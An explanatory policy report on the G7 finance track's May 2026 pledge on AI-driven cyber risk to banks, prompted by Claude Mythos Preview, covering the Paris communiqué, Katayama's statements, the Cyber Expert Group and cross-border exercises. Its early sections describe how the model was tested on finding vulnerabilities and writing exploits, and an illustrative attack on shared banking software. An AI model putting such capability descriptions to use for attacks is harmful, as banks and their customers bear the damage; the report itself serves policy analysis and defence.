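# The G7 finance ministers' May 2026 pledge on AI cyber risk and what the June 2026 Evian summit adopted

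## What is Claude Mythos, and which G7 bodies deal with cyber risk to banks?

On 18 and 19 May 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies and the European Union, met in Paris and agreed to work on the cyber risk that AI models such as Claude Mythos pose to the financial system. Japanese press reports said that concrete countermeasures would be ready by the leaders' summit in Evian, France, on 15 to 17 June. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) (the Evian growth statement) contains no such measures and sets no deadline. In it, the leaders asked for more discussion, information sharing and best practices, in words close to those the finance chiefs of the G7 (2026) had used in their communiqué of 19 May. The clearest operational step came only in October, when the finance chiefs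 decided on joint exercises against AI-driven attacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). Officials had not announced a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

### What Mythos can do

Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and Anthropic did not build it as a hacking tool. It became known for finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. A patch is an update that fixes a vulnerability, but the flaw remains on any machine without the patch. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to break in, and writing one used to take expertise that few people have.

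Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It would have let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, prompted the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to run. The model looked for possible flaws in the code, ran the program to test for them, and wrote up what it found with a demonstration. A second run of the model then checked whether the finding was real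 and worth reporting. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work, which suggests that other developers' general-purpose models would gain it too.

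Those figures come from the developer, but a British government body, the AI Security Institute, also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

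The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A large bank's network is presumably well defended, though those of its smaller suppliers may not be.

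The April figures were out of date by the time the finance ministers met. In mid-May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer version completed the same network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

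### Restricted release, and the versions that followed

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public, reasoning that the skills that let a model repair software also let it attack software, and that the repairs had hardly begun. In April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Patching was slow partly because specialists checked the most serious reports by hand before passing them on, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and the maintainers then had to write and distribute a fix. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if AI companies released the models carelessly.

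Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on the same day as the model. The project was meant to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. The launch partners were mostly technology and security firms, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

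All the launch partners were American. A finance ministry in Tokyo or Paris therefore had reason to worry that attackers with similar tools might target its banks before those banks could use the model themselves. By June, G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

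The name "Mythos" covers more than one model. The ministers in Paris were discussing Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards in which separate AI systems screen for requests about cyberattacks and some other dangerous subjects, and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards and was available only to Glasswing participants. Anthropic described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. The company suspended access to both models after a US order of 12 June and later restored it.

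Models have kept improving since then. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to security professionals through a vetting programme with three levels of access.

### Why finance is exposed

Any company that runs software has reason to worry about AI that finds flaws in it, and banks have three more. They owe each other money throughout the day, so a bank that cannot pay soon becomes a problem for the banks expecting its payments. Many payments now settle within seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and stop it. Banks also buy much of their technology from the same suppliers. The French Treasury's *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026), the press kit for the Paris meeting, ranks cyber risk first among the financial sector's operational risks, partly because the sector depends increasingly on information technology, and on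 outside providers in particular.

Slow patching makes this worse. A bank's central ledger may run on decades-old software with many newer systems attached to it, and a hasty update can halt payments. So banks test patches first and install them in planned windows, often at night or over a weekend. This routine is sensible as long as attackers also need weeks to build an exploit, but it looks much less safe when a model can build one overnight.

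Frontier models cut the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated cyberattack requires, according to *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper adds that defenders can use the same models to find flaws, detect threats and respond to incidents faster. In a speech on AI and financial stability, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called on central banks to adapt fast and cooperate across borders.

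If forty banks in different countries used the same program to exchange files of payment instructions, one flaw in it could become a problem for several of them.

1. An attacker sets a capable model to work on the program. It finds a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server, and produces an exploit by the next morning. The attacker quietly enters three of the banks.
2. A week later the supplier discovers the flaw and issues a patch. This helps every bank that installs it at once, but it also helps other attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program and see what the supplier repaired. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for flaws of exactly this sort, already known but not yet widely patched.
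3. Some banks install the patch the same night. Others need three weeks to test it against older systems, and during those weeks more attackers get in.
4. At Bank A, one of the slow ones, an attacker locks the payment servers. Bank A was due to send Bank B €400 million that afternoon, and Bank B had counted on the money to make payments of its own. Bank B now has to borrow or pay late.
5. Other banks cannot tell whether messages from Bank A are genuine, so they cut their connections to it, which stops its legitimate payments too. A few take their own file servers offline as a precaution.

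The damage in this scenario comes from missed payments and lost trust, though nobody has stolen anything yet. Reasonable precautions cause much of it. The defenders might have stopped the attack early. The supplier could have run a similar model on its own program and found the flaw first, or Bank A's security staff could have spotted the intruder before the servers locked.

This is difficult for governments because the information is scattered. Bank A's supervisor hears about the locked servers, the central bank in Bank B's country sees late payments, and a cybersecurity agency in a third country may be the first to understand the flaw. Somebody has to combine this information within hours and decide when it is safe to reconnect Bank A. The G7 has expert groups for this sort of coordination between countries.

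### How the G7 works

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings and sets the agenda. France has held it since 1 January 2026. The United States holds it in 2027 and will take over any unfinished work.

Most of the preparation for a G7 summit happens well below the level of the leaders. The G7 divides its work into tracks, each under the ministers for a subject such as trade, foreign affairs or digital policy. The finance track brings together finance ministers and central bank governors several times a year. In 2026 they met in Washington in April and then in Paris for the main meeting before the summit. Further meetings were planned after Evian, in the United States at the turn of September and in Bangkok in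 October. The French Treasury presented the Paris meeting as the place where ministers would prepare economic decisions for the leaders to take up in June. An official answering press questions afterwards also said such finance meetings had "a central role in shaping the Leaders' Communiqué", according to a transcript published by Mondo Visione. It was therefore reasonable to expect that anything the ministers and governors produced on AI in Paris would reappear at Evian in some form.

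Nation Thailand reported that Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, and Kazuo Ueda, the governor of the Bank of Japan, represented Japan in Paris. Katayama told reporters about the exercises planned for October.

G7 statements have no legal force, because the group is informal, with no founding treaty and no power to make rules. Binding requirements for banks have to come from national or EU authorities, which in 2026 were also giving banks their own guidance on AI. G7 statements typically express intent and leave each government to decide what to do. In the Paris communiqué, for example, the G7 ministers and governors supported a set of international recommendations on investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system, and said they would "encourage implementation across jurisdictions".

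A joint statement can still matter because it can give a group of officials a task, and it gives everyone else something to hold governments to. How much it matters depends on whether the text specifies who must act, what they must produce, and by when.

### The groups that handle cyber risk

Two G7 groups have similar names and different members, and press reports do not always keep them apart.

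The G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) is part of the finance track, and its members come from the G7's financial authorities. In its September 2025 statement on AI, the group described its job as advising finance ministers and central bank governors on cybersecurity policy relevant to the security and resilience of the financial system (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). A UK government page, *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025), collects the documents the group has issued since 2016, many of them short sets of "fundamental elements" on subjects such as ransomware.

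The CEG also runs cross-border coordination exercises, in which the authorities practise their joint response to a large cyberattack. The US Treasury (2026) listed finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities among the participants in the latest one, which ended on the day the Paris meeting opened. The group has also recently published best practices on reconnection, the problem that Bank A and its neighbours face at the end of the example above. The CEG does not supervise banks and cannot order them to patch anything, but its members can do so in their own countries, as far as national law allows.

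The Cybersecurity Working Group sits outside the finance track. It brings together national cybersecurity authorities such as France's ANSSI, which hosted its meeting in Paris on 27 May, eight days after the finance ministers had finished. The declaration from that meeting defines the group as a platform for coordination on cyber threats, new technologies, critical infrastructure and digital supply chains (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), so its remit covers hospitals and power grids as much as banks. Its four priorities for 2026 were new encryption to withstand quantum computers, the security risks to and from advanced AI, telecommunications, and small and medium-sized firms, and did not include finance.

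In the hypothetical case, the agencies in the Cybersecurity Working Group would be the natural choice to analyse the flaw in the file-transfer program and warn its users in every industry. The authorities in the CEG would deal with the late payments and the decision to reconnect Bank A. Each side would need information the other had, so the two groups have a practical reason to talk to each other.

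The third body, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), is not part of the G7. The G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, set it up to monitor risks to the global financial system. The wider membership matters for cyber risk because countries outside the G7 share software and payment links with those inside it. The FSB works mainly through reports and recommendations, which, like G7 statements, countries have to put into effect themselves. French officials wanted the finance track's work on cyber crises and frontier AI to support the FSB's own work. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England, and the French Treasury listed him in both roles among the participants in Paris.

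## What did the finance ministers and central bank governors promise in Paris?

The ministers and governors promised little in writing. They wrote that the CEG, the finance track's expert group on cybersecurity, was mapping the cyber risks and opportunities of AI and would share information and identify best practices "where appropriate". They set no date for this work. The June deadline comes from Satsuki Katayama, the Japanese finance minister, who told reporters in Paris on 18 May that the G7 had agreed to develop concrete measures toward the Evian summit.

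### How Mythos reached the G7 agenda

The Paris meeting opened less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Within days of the announcement, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent summoned the heads of several big Wall Street banks, along with Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell, to discuss the weaknesses Mythos had exposed, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). On 12 April, International Monetary Fund (IMF) head Kristalina Georgieva warned that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks from AI, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026).

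The IMF and the World Bank held their spring meetings in Washington that week, and the finance chiefs of the G7 and the G20 met alongside them. Most had expected to discuss the war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but The Irish Times reported that many ended up wanting to talk about little except Mythos. Bailey, the FSB's chair, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head and a former chief of staff to Bessent, expected the subject to be essential to the international agenda for the next few months. Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, told governments to be ready to act when an attack came, as well as to write policy frameworks.

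The French finance ministry (2026) listed three topics for the G7 finance chiefs' meeting on 15 April: the economic consequences of the war, critical minerals and support for Ukraine. PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* reports that two unnamed people told Bloomberg that officials at the meeting had also discussed the need for an international framework to govern AI, with no clear next steps. Both accounts can be right, since the French summary covered only what the presidency considered major priorities. If the ministers did discuss AI, they did not publicly assign anyone to work on it.

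Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was more open than most and said that day that he wanted to raise Mythos with his counterparts, according to *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by The Star. Later that week he told the BBC that they had discussed it extensively. He compared Mythos with the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane that the war had closed to most traffic. He said ministers at least knew where the strait was and how large it was, whereas Mythos was "an unknown, unknown" (interview republished by MyJoyOnline).

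The G20 might have been the better forum, because attackers also target banks outside the G7. But the G20 finance meeting on 16 April ended with no joint statement, and the United States, which chaired it, held no press conference afterwards, according to Jiji Press' *G-20 Finance Chiefs' Meeting Ends without Joint Statement* (2026). Many participants had complained about a war the United States was fighting. The next morning, at a restricted breakfast for the ministers who steer the IMF, Bessent gave a detailed presentation on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Katayama, Japan's finance minister, described the presentation in *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), translated excerpts published by the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the Japanese financial regulator for which she is also minister.

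Access to Mythos caused friction from the beginning. PYMNTS reported that several European officials were pressing their American colleagues to share what they knew. Most European regulators had not been able to test the model, so they could not judge how dangerous it was to the banks they supervised. Even the US Treasury's technology team was still trying to get access in mid-April, according to The Star. Some regulators doubted that governments could coordinate a response while they were quarrelling over the Middle East. Bailey told the Financial Times that if regulators write rules too early they may miss the target or distort the technology, and if they write them too late "things can get out of control".

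On 22 April Katayama confirmed that she would meet Japan's three largest banks, the central bank and the Tokyo Stock Exchange that Friday. In the Japanese FSA's transcript for that day, she said that finance ministers and central bank governors discuss threats of this kind at the G7 and the G20. She added that the chair of the Eurogroup, the group of euro-area finance ministers, had expressed strong concern about Mythos to her in person. She described the meeting with the banks as a way to begin discussions and was not yet asking for decisions.

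### Bessent's visit to Tokyo

By the second week of May she wanted more than that. On 7 May the IMF had published a new warning that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave banks short of funding and disrupt wider markets, and had called for more international cooperation, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026). Bessent came to Tokyo on 11 May, had dinner with Katayama for about two hours, and met her again for 35 minutes the next morning.

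The Japanese FSA's transcript for 12 May records what Katayama told reporters as soon as the second meeting ended. She told Bessent that allies should respond together to the cyber threats that come with advances in AI, and he agreed. She also learned that the US Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks on "protocols" with the companies that build the most capable models, though she did not explain what the protocols covered. The American side was moving toward sharing its information with Japan. Katayama thought China could catch up within six months or a year, and said she and Bessent agreed on the need to keep unfriendly actors from using such technology as a weapon. They would meet next at the G7 in Paris, which she called one of the places to take the work further.

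Okasaka (2026) reports in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* that Japan was meanwhile setting up a working group of banks, technology firms and officials that would draw on information from the US government.

These talks produced a tangible result, but outside the G7. On 2 June Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected defenders access to Mythos. According to that day's transcript from Japan's FSA, she said her ministry and the US Treasury had agreed on this some time before and had coordinated the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's. So Japan went to Paris with a bilateral deal done or nearly done, which may explain why its minister spoke more confidently about access to the models than anyone else there.

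### The cybersecurity paragraph

AI was not a main subject of the Paris meeting. The French finance ministry's announcement, *France's G7 Presidency* (2026), listed three priorities: trade and savings imbalances, partnerships with developing countries, and critical minerals. It mentioned cybersecurity in a later paragraph, among current affairs that members would also discuss. The French Treasury's published programme scheduled a single 90-minute session on the Monday afternoon for financial stability, new technologies and extreme weather.

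The ministers and governors addressed cyber risk in one five-sentence paragraph of their 19 May communiqué, and only the last sentence concerns AI.

In the paragraph's first sentence, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors say they are "committed to take actions" to strengthen their shared ability to respond and to prepare the financial sector better, but they do not name any of the actions. This is the strongest language in the paragraph, and the only place where they commit themselves rather than describe what their experts do.

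The second sentence gives an example, a cross-border coordination exercise that the G7 authorities had just completed. The exercise shows that the finance track can organise something practical, but it is not a promise of future action.

The CEG and a separate G7 working group are continuing to study the risks from quantum technologies and how well the financial sector is prepared for them. This work is unrelated to Mythos, although the pledge covers both subjects in the same paragraph and the CEG works on both.

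According to the fourth sentence, the CEG "will" address the management of cyber incidents and undertake broader threat assessments and "other cyber-related priorities". Incident management would cover the decision to reconnect Bank A in the example above, and a broader threat assessment would naturally include attackers with AI. But that last phrase could cover anything the CEG chooses to do, and the ministers did not ask to see any particular document as a result of the work.

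The final sentence contains the promise on AI. The CEG, building on past work, "is undertaking additional efforts to map" the cybersecurity risks and opportunities related to AI and, "where appropriate", to improve information sharing and identify best practices. The ministers cited recent developments in frontier AI models as the reason.

That sentence is in the present tense, so the ministers were describing work that had already begun. They asked for opportunities to be mapped as well as risks, which is sensible because such models also help defenders. "Map" is a modest verb, since mapping a risk means finding out where it lies and how large it is, and leaving others to fix it. The ministers didn't name Mythos or Anthropic, though everyone at the meeting must have known which developments they meant.

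"Where appropriate" comes after the mapping and before the other two tasks, so on a natural reading the CEG must do the mapping and has discretion over the rest. Such a hedge can be justified, because information about an unpatched flaw is dangerous and each additional recipient could leak it. Some of the information also belongs to companies that shared it in confidence. But the phrase would equally suit a government that did not want to share much. The ministers did not specify who decides what is appropriate, or whether the CEG would share with other G7 authorities, banks, the AI companies, or countries outside the group.

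Katayama said she had asked at the meeting for quick patching and for like-minded countries to have access to frontier models. The communiqué mentions neither.

### The AI paragraph and the dashboard

The same chapter of the communiqué has a separate paragraph headed "AI", which is mostly about economics; the ministers dealt with Mythos elsewhere. The G7 ministers and governors welcomed continuing talks between officials and large financial institutions about the opportunities and risks of AI in finance. They also thanked their central banks and ministries for monitoring how AI spreads through businesses and how firms expect it to affect productivity and employment.

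The communiqué also mentions the G7's Central Bank Digitalization Working Group, which surveys businesses about their adoption of AI. The group's findings "may be incorporated" into the G7 AI dashboard, which the ministers expected to be updated in November. That is the communiqué's only date for any work on AI, and it falls five months after Evian. The surveys cover how many firms use AI and for what, which might be very useful to a central bank forecasting employment but would not help a bank that has to install an urgent patch.

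The finance chiefs issued a second statement on 19 May, after consultations with Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. It covers the war, exchange rates, monetary policy and global imbalances, but not AI or cyber risk. The closest it comes is a commitment by central banks to the resilience of the financial system in general. The G7 officials presented the statement as the outcome of their own discussion, which the partner countries had "welcomed". The Paris texts therefore give these four countries no part in the work on AI and cyber risk.

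### What Katayama said on 18 and 19 May

Katayama briefed reporters on the evening of Monday 18 May, the day before the G7 published the communiqué, and went well beyond it. According to the Japanese FSA's transcript, she first reported what she had told the meeting. She had said that frontier models were making remarkable progress and that she expected new versions from OpenAI and Google to follow Mythos. She had also said that countries should deal with the risks promptly, including by applying patches, and that like-minded countries should have access to the models so that they could reduce their vulnerabilities together. She wanted the G7 to respond to any attack in a united way, and said such matters should be "decided by the time of the G7 Leaders' Summit".

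Katayama said the group had agreed that G7 experts would monitor cyber risks closely, members would promptly share measures for dealing with them, and the G7 would "develop further concrete measures toward the Summit in Evian", including measures related to frontier models.

When a reporter asked what such measures might be, Katayama could not say much, because the ministers had discussed AI over a closed lunch under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The French programme had reserved the lunch for global imbalances, so the ministers seem to have discussed AI before its scheduled slot or returned to it afterwards. She did say that Bessent had given a very detailed explanation, that there was broad agreement on a coordinated response, and that speakers had mentioned both the G7 and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United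 States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Cyber experts and the ministers' deputies would work "intensively" over the coming month to develop the measures.

A second reporter pointed out that some countries had far better access to Mythos than others. Katayama replied that no country had objected to wider access after hearing the American explanation, and that many seemed to expect to move in the same direction as Japan, through arrangements such as Project Glasswing. She admitted that concrete measures would take further work, and said it would be "very interesting" to see how much of this the leaders would put in their declaration. Her wording suggests that she did not yet have a firm agreement on the content.

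Katayama and Kazuo Ueda, the governor of the Bank of Japan, held their joint press conference 24 hours later. The Japanese FSA's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) contains one sentence from her on AI. She said that, in light of models such as Mythos, the ministers and governors had agreed to strengthen the exchange of information among G7 experts and to advance efforts to identify best practices. She did not repeat the phrase "concrete measures" or connect the work on AI with Evian. The summary includes no remarks by Ueda, so it does not show what the Bank of Japan thought of the plan.

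At this second press conference, in answer to a question about China, Katayama spoke of the central role of finance meetings in shaping the leaders' communiqué. She gave critical minerals as an example of something that might carry over into the leaders' text, so her remark is weak evidence of a promise about AI.

Katayama's account may have changed between the two evenings because she first reported the Monday discussion as she had understood it, and other delegations preferred a softer text. But officials usually draft communiqués well before ministers arrive, so the wording may have been fixed all along, and on Tuesday she may have been summarising the published version. The transcripts are compatible with both explanations. In either case, the agreement she described on 18 May was oral, and the ministers did not write it into the document they all approved.

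### Where the June deadline comes from

The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported the deadline to readers abroad in two slightly different articles. The first, *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026), appeared on 18 May. According to this report, the officials had agreed to share information and draw up concrete measures against AI cyberattacks. The report gave no date for this work and mentioned the June summit only because Katayama had told the others that the G7 should reach a decision by then.

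The second, Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026), followed a day later. It stated without attribution that the G7 nations would come up with specific countermeasures ahead of their summit. The sentence comes directly after a quotation from the communiqué about information sharing and best practices, so a reader could easily assume that it also came from the communiqué.

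Katayama's statement on 18 May that the G7 had agreed to develop concrete measures "toward the Summit" is close to the unattributed sentence and is almost certainly its source. Her wording is a little weaker than a deadline, because ministers can work toward a summit without finishing by then. But the FSA labels its English text a provisional translation, so the word "toward" is only weak evidence of what she meant.

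Other coverage of the meeting does not confirm her account. *G7 finance ministers urge action on economic imbalances, some point to China* (Martinez, Lawder and Thomas, 2026), a long Reuters round-up, does not mention AI or cyber risk. It quotes Katayama on the pressure for leaders to agree on actions at Evian, but she was talking about trade imbalances. AFP's *France says G7 finance talks 'frank, sometimes difficult'* (2026) covers the closing remarks of Roland Lescure, the French finance minister and chair of the meeting, and does not mention AI either. The French Treasury's calendar of the finance track's work for the year lists only the meeting on critical minerals and the summit itself for June. The Nation, a Thai newspaper, did report the June date, but its article follows Jiji's first report so closely that it cannot count as separate confirmation.

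The deadline therefore rests on one minister's account. Katayama was in the room, and she gave details that would be odd to invent, such as who would do the work and for how long. But she had also argued for a decision by June, which gave her a reason to interpret a polite discussion as agreement. The ministers most likely did agree, orally and loosely, to have their experts prepare something before Evian. It is fair to ask whether the experts did so, but the G7 as a whole can't fairly be accused of missing a deadline it never published.

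### How concrete was the Paris text?

Both Katayama and Jiji Press referred to concrete or specific measures without defining them. In the rest of this report, a concrete measure is one for which somebody has stated who will act, what they will do, by when, with what means, and how they will report the results.

Three sentences are enough for a pledge that anyone could check a year later, as this invented example shows. By 1 September, each G7 central bank will appoint a duty officer with the authority to reconnect a bank such as Bank A. The central banks will pay for the staff. In October, the CEG will telephone every officer without warning and then publish how many answered within an hour.

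The table applies the five questions to the Paris promises and to Katayama's oral version. For comparison, the last row is a promise on another subject from the same communiqué.

| Promise | Who acts | What they do | By when | With what means | How they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping of AI cyber risks | CEG | Map risks and opportunities | No date | "Past work" | Not stated |
| Information sharing and best practices | CEG | Improve sharing and identify practices, "where appropriate" | No date | Not stated | Not stated |
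| AI dashboard | Not stated | Update the dashboard | November | Possibly business surveys | Publication |
| Katayama's account of 18 May | Cyber experts and ministers' deputies | Develop "concrete measures" | Toward Evian, in mid-June | Not stated | Perhaps in the leaders' declaration |
| Event on critical minerals | G7 finance track | Bring officials, lenders and industry together | 10 June | A session alongside a business summit | Not stated |

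On AI and cyber risk, the communiqué fully answers the first question and partly answers the second. Naming the CEG was useful because an expert group can claim time and staff for a task its ministers have given it. The dashboard commitment is more specific about dates and reporting, but it is not a cyber measure. Katayama's version adds a rough date but does not specify the measures.

Although a G7 communiqué is a statement of intent, this one gave dates for other work where the ministers had evidently agreed on them. They announced the critical minerals event for 10 June and a workshop on private credit for the second half of 2026, and they looked forward to a report on digital taxation by the end of the year.

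The ministers could have set a public date for finishing the mapping, or asked the CEG to report back when they met again in Bangkok in October, without giving anything away to an attacker. Cyber officials do have good reason to keep their plans private, and a public communiqué should not list weaknesses in payment systems. The CEG may also have had an internal schedule, and the month of intensive work that Katayama described suggests that it had at least an informal one.

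## What did G7 expert groups do before the summit?

The CEG apparently published nothing between the Paris communiqué of 19 May and the Evian summit in response to the request to map AI's cyber risks. It had issued a general statement on AI eight months earlier and finished a large exercise on the day the Paris meeting opened, so neither could be a response. In those four weeks, the national cybersecurity agencies, which work outside the finance track, published the G7 text that dealt most directly with AI that finds software flaws.

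### What the CEG had already published

The ministers wrote in Paris that the G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) was building on past work. The most relevant part of that work is the five-page statement on AI and cybersecurity that the group issued in September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The statement describes how defenders can use AI to spot odd behaviour on a network, detect fraud and decide which patches to install first. It also describes how attackers can use AI to write convincing phishing messages, disguise malicious software and search for a way into a network. Finally, it covers attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting the data they learn from.

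The experts were cautious about automated exploits. Their statement describes AI as a way to speed up an attacker's reconnaissance, which "could lead to increased effectiveness of attacks". They identified the right danger, but by April 2026 a model was writing complete exploits overnight.

Most of the advice consists of questions that a bank "may consider", such as whether its incident plans cover attacks that use AI and whether it has enough staff who understand the technology. The CEG suggested that financial authorities build up their own expertise, encourage senior managers to take an interest, keep in touch with technology firms and academics, and add AI to their existing risk processes. None of the questions covers how quickly a bank can install an urgent patch, which mattered most for Bank A in the earlier example.

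The CEG also wrote that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". A bank could ignore the statement's questions without breaking a rule, unless its national supervisor legally required it to answer them.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, which came out in July 2025, has little to do with AI but a lot to do with Bank A. It deals with whether and when other institutions should reconnect to one that they have cut off after an attack. The process has four core phases and a fifth that follows them. In Bank A's case they would look like this:

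1. **Assess.** Bank A works out how the attacker got in, and what the attack has done to its systems, customers and suppliers.
2. **Remediate.** It restores its systems to a state it can trust, and gathers evidence that it has done so.
3. **Assure.** The person accountable for security at Bank A signs a statement that reconnection is safe, ideally with an investigation by an independent security company behind it. Bank B can ask for further proof.
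4. **Reconnect.** Bank A connects to a few institutions first and sends test transactions. If these go through correctly, it connects to the rest, and everyone watches the traffic more closely than usual.
5. **Recover.** Normal business resumes and the crisis teams stand down.

The CEG took these phases from frameworks that industry groups in Britain and the United States had already developed. Each institution still decides whether to reconnect, and the CEG describes the paper as guidance that countries and firms can adapt. Its main use is to let a bank in Tokyo and a bank in Frankfurt mean the same thing when they ask Bank A for assurance. The CEG also points out that banks with a good fallback arrangement are under less pressure to reconnect quickly.

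The framework is designed for incidents involving a single compromised organisation and its clients. If attackers used the same flaw against twenty banks in one week, all twenty would want an independent investigation at once, and there may not be enough security companies to do the work. AI makes that situation more likely, so an update from the CEG could have been useful here.

In December 2025 the group added principles for responding collectively to large incidents. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) argued that the more closely countries align their procedures, the better they can respond to a widespread incident, and that financial authorities need to cooperate with each other and with technology suppliers, police and cybersecurity agencies. ABA Banking Journal's *G7 paper seeks to align financial sector cyber incident responses across borders* (2025) describes these principles as also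 nonbinding and names the US Treasury and the Bank of England as the group's chairs. This matters for the Paris request because the US Treasury was the finance ministry with the closest contacts among the companies that build frontier models, so one of the group's chairs probably knew more about these models than most of its members did.

The latest of the earlier documents is the G7 Cyber Expert Group's (2026) January roadmap for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. A sufficiently advanced quantum computer could break much of the encryption that banks now use, and attackers can already copy encrypted data and store it to decrypt later. The group set out six phases, starting with making executives aware of the problem and taking an inventory of the encryption in use, and ending with continuous checks on the new systems. It suggested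 2035 as an overall target for the financial sector and 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems.

The roadmap is no more binding than the rest, but it does contain dates. The CEG suggested a timetable for a threat that may be ten years away, while the Paris communiqué gave none for AI models that already existed. This is partly because several governments and standards bodies had converged on 2035, which gave the group a widely used date to adopt, while there was no agreed timetable for AI-driven attacks.

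### The exercise that ended on 18 May

The Paris communiqué mentioned the cross-border coordination exercise (CBCE) only in passing, and the public learned almost nothing else about it until 31 July, when several G7 authorities published near-identical accounts.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes an exercise that simulated a large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions. The authorities tested improvements that earlier simulations and workshops had suggested for incident response, recovery, and crisis communication. In the Bank A example, the authorities would have to do all three within hours.

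G7 financial authorities have held cyber exercises for years. The finance ministers themselves took part in one at a virtual meeting in November 2021, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Virtual Meeting* (2021). The closest comparison for 2026 is the exercise of 17 April 2024, which the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024) describes in a little more detail.

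| | 2024 exercise | 2026 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 April 2024 | Ended 18 May 2026 |
| Scenario | Large attack on financial firms and market infrastructure in all G7 jurisdictions | Large attack across all G7 jurisdictions |
| Authorities | 23, including finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities | The same four types, number not given |
| Private firms | Took part | Not mentioned |
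| AI in the scenario | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Public account | One week later | More than ten weeks later |

The press release doesn't mention private firms. They may have been absent, or the release may just have been too short to include them. The difference matters because private banks make many of the decisions in a real crisis. In the example, the other banks cut off Bank A before any authority told them to. An exercise for officials alone can test whether Bank of Japan officials know whom to call in Paris, but it can't show how private banks would behave in a crisis.

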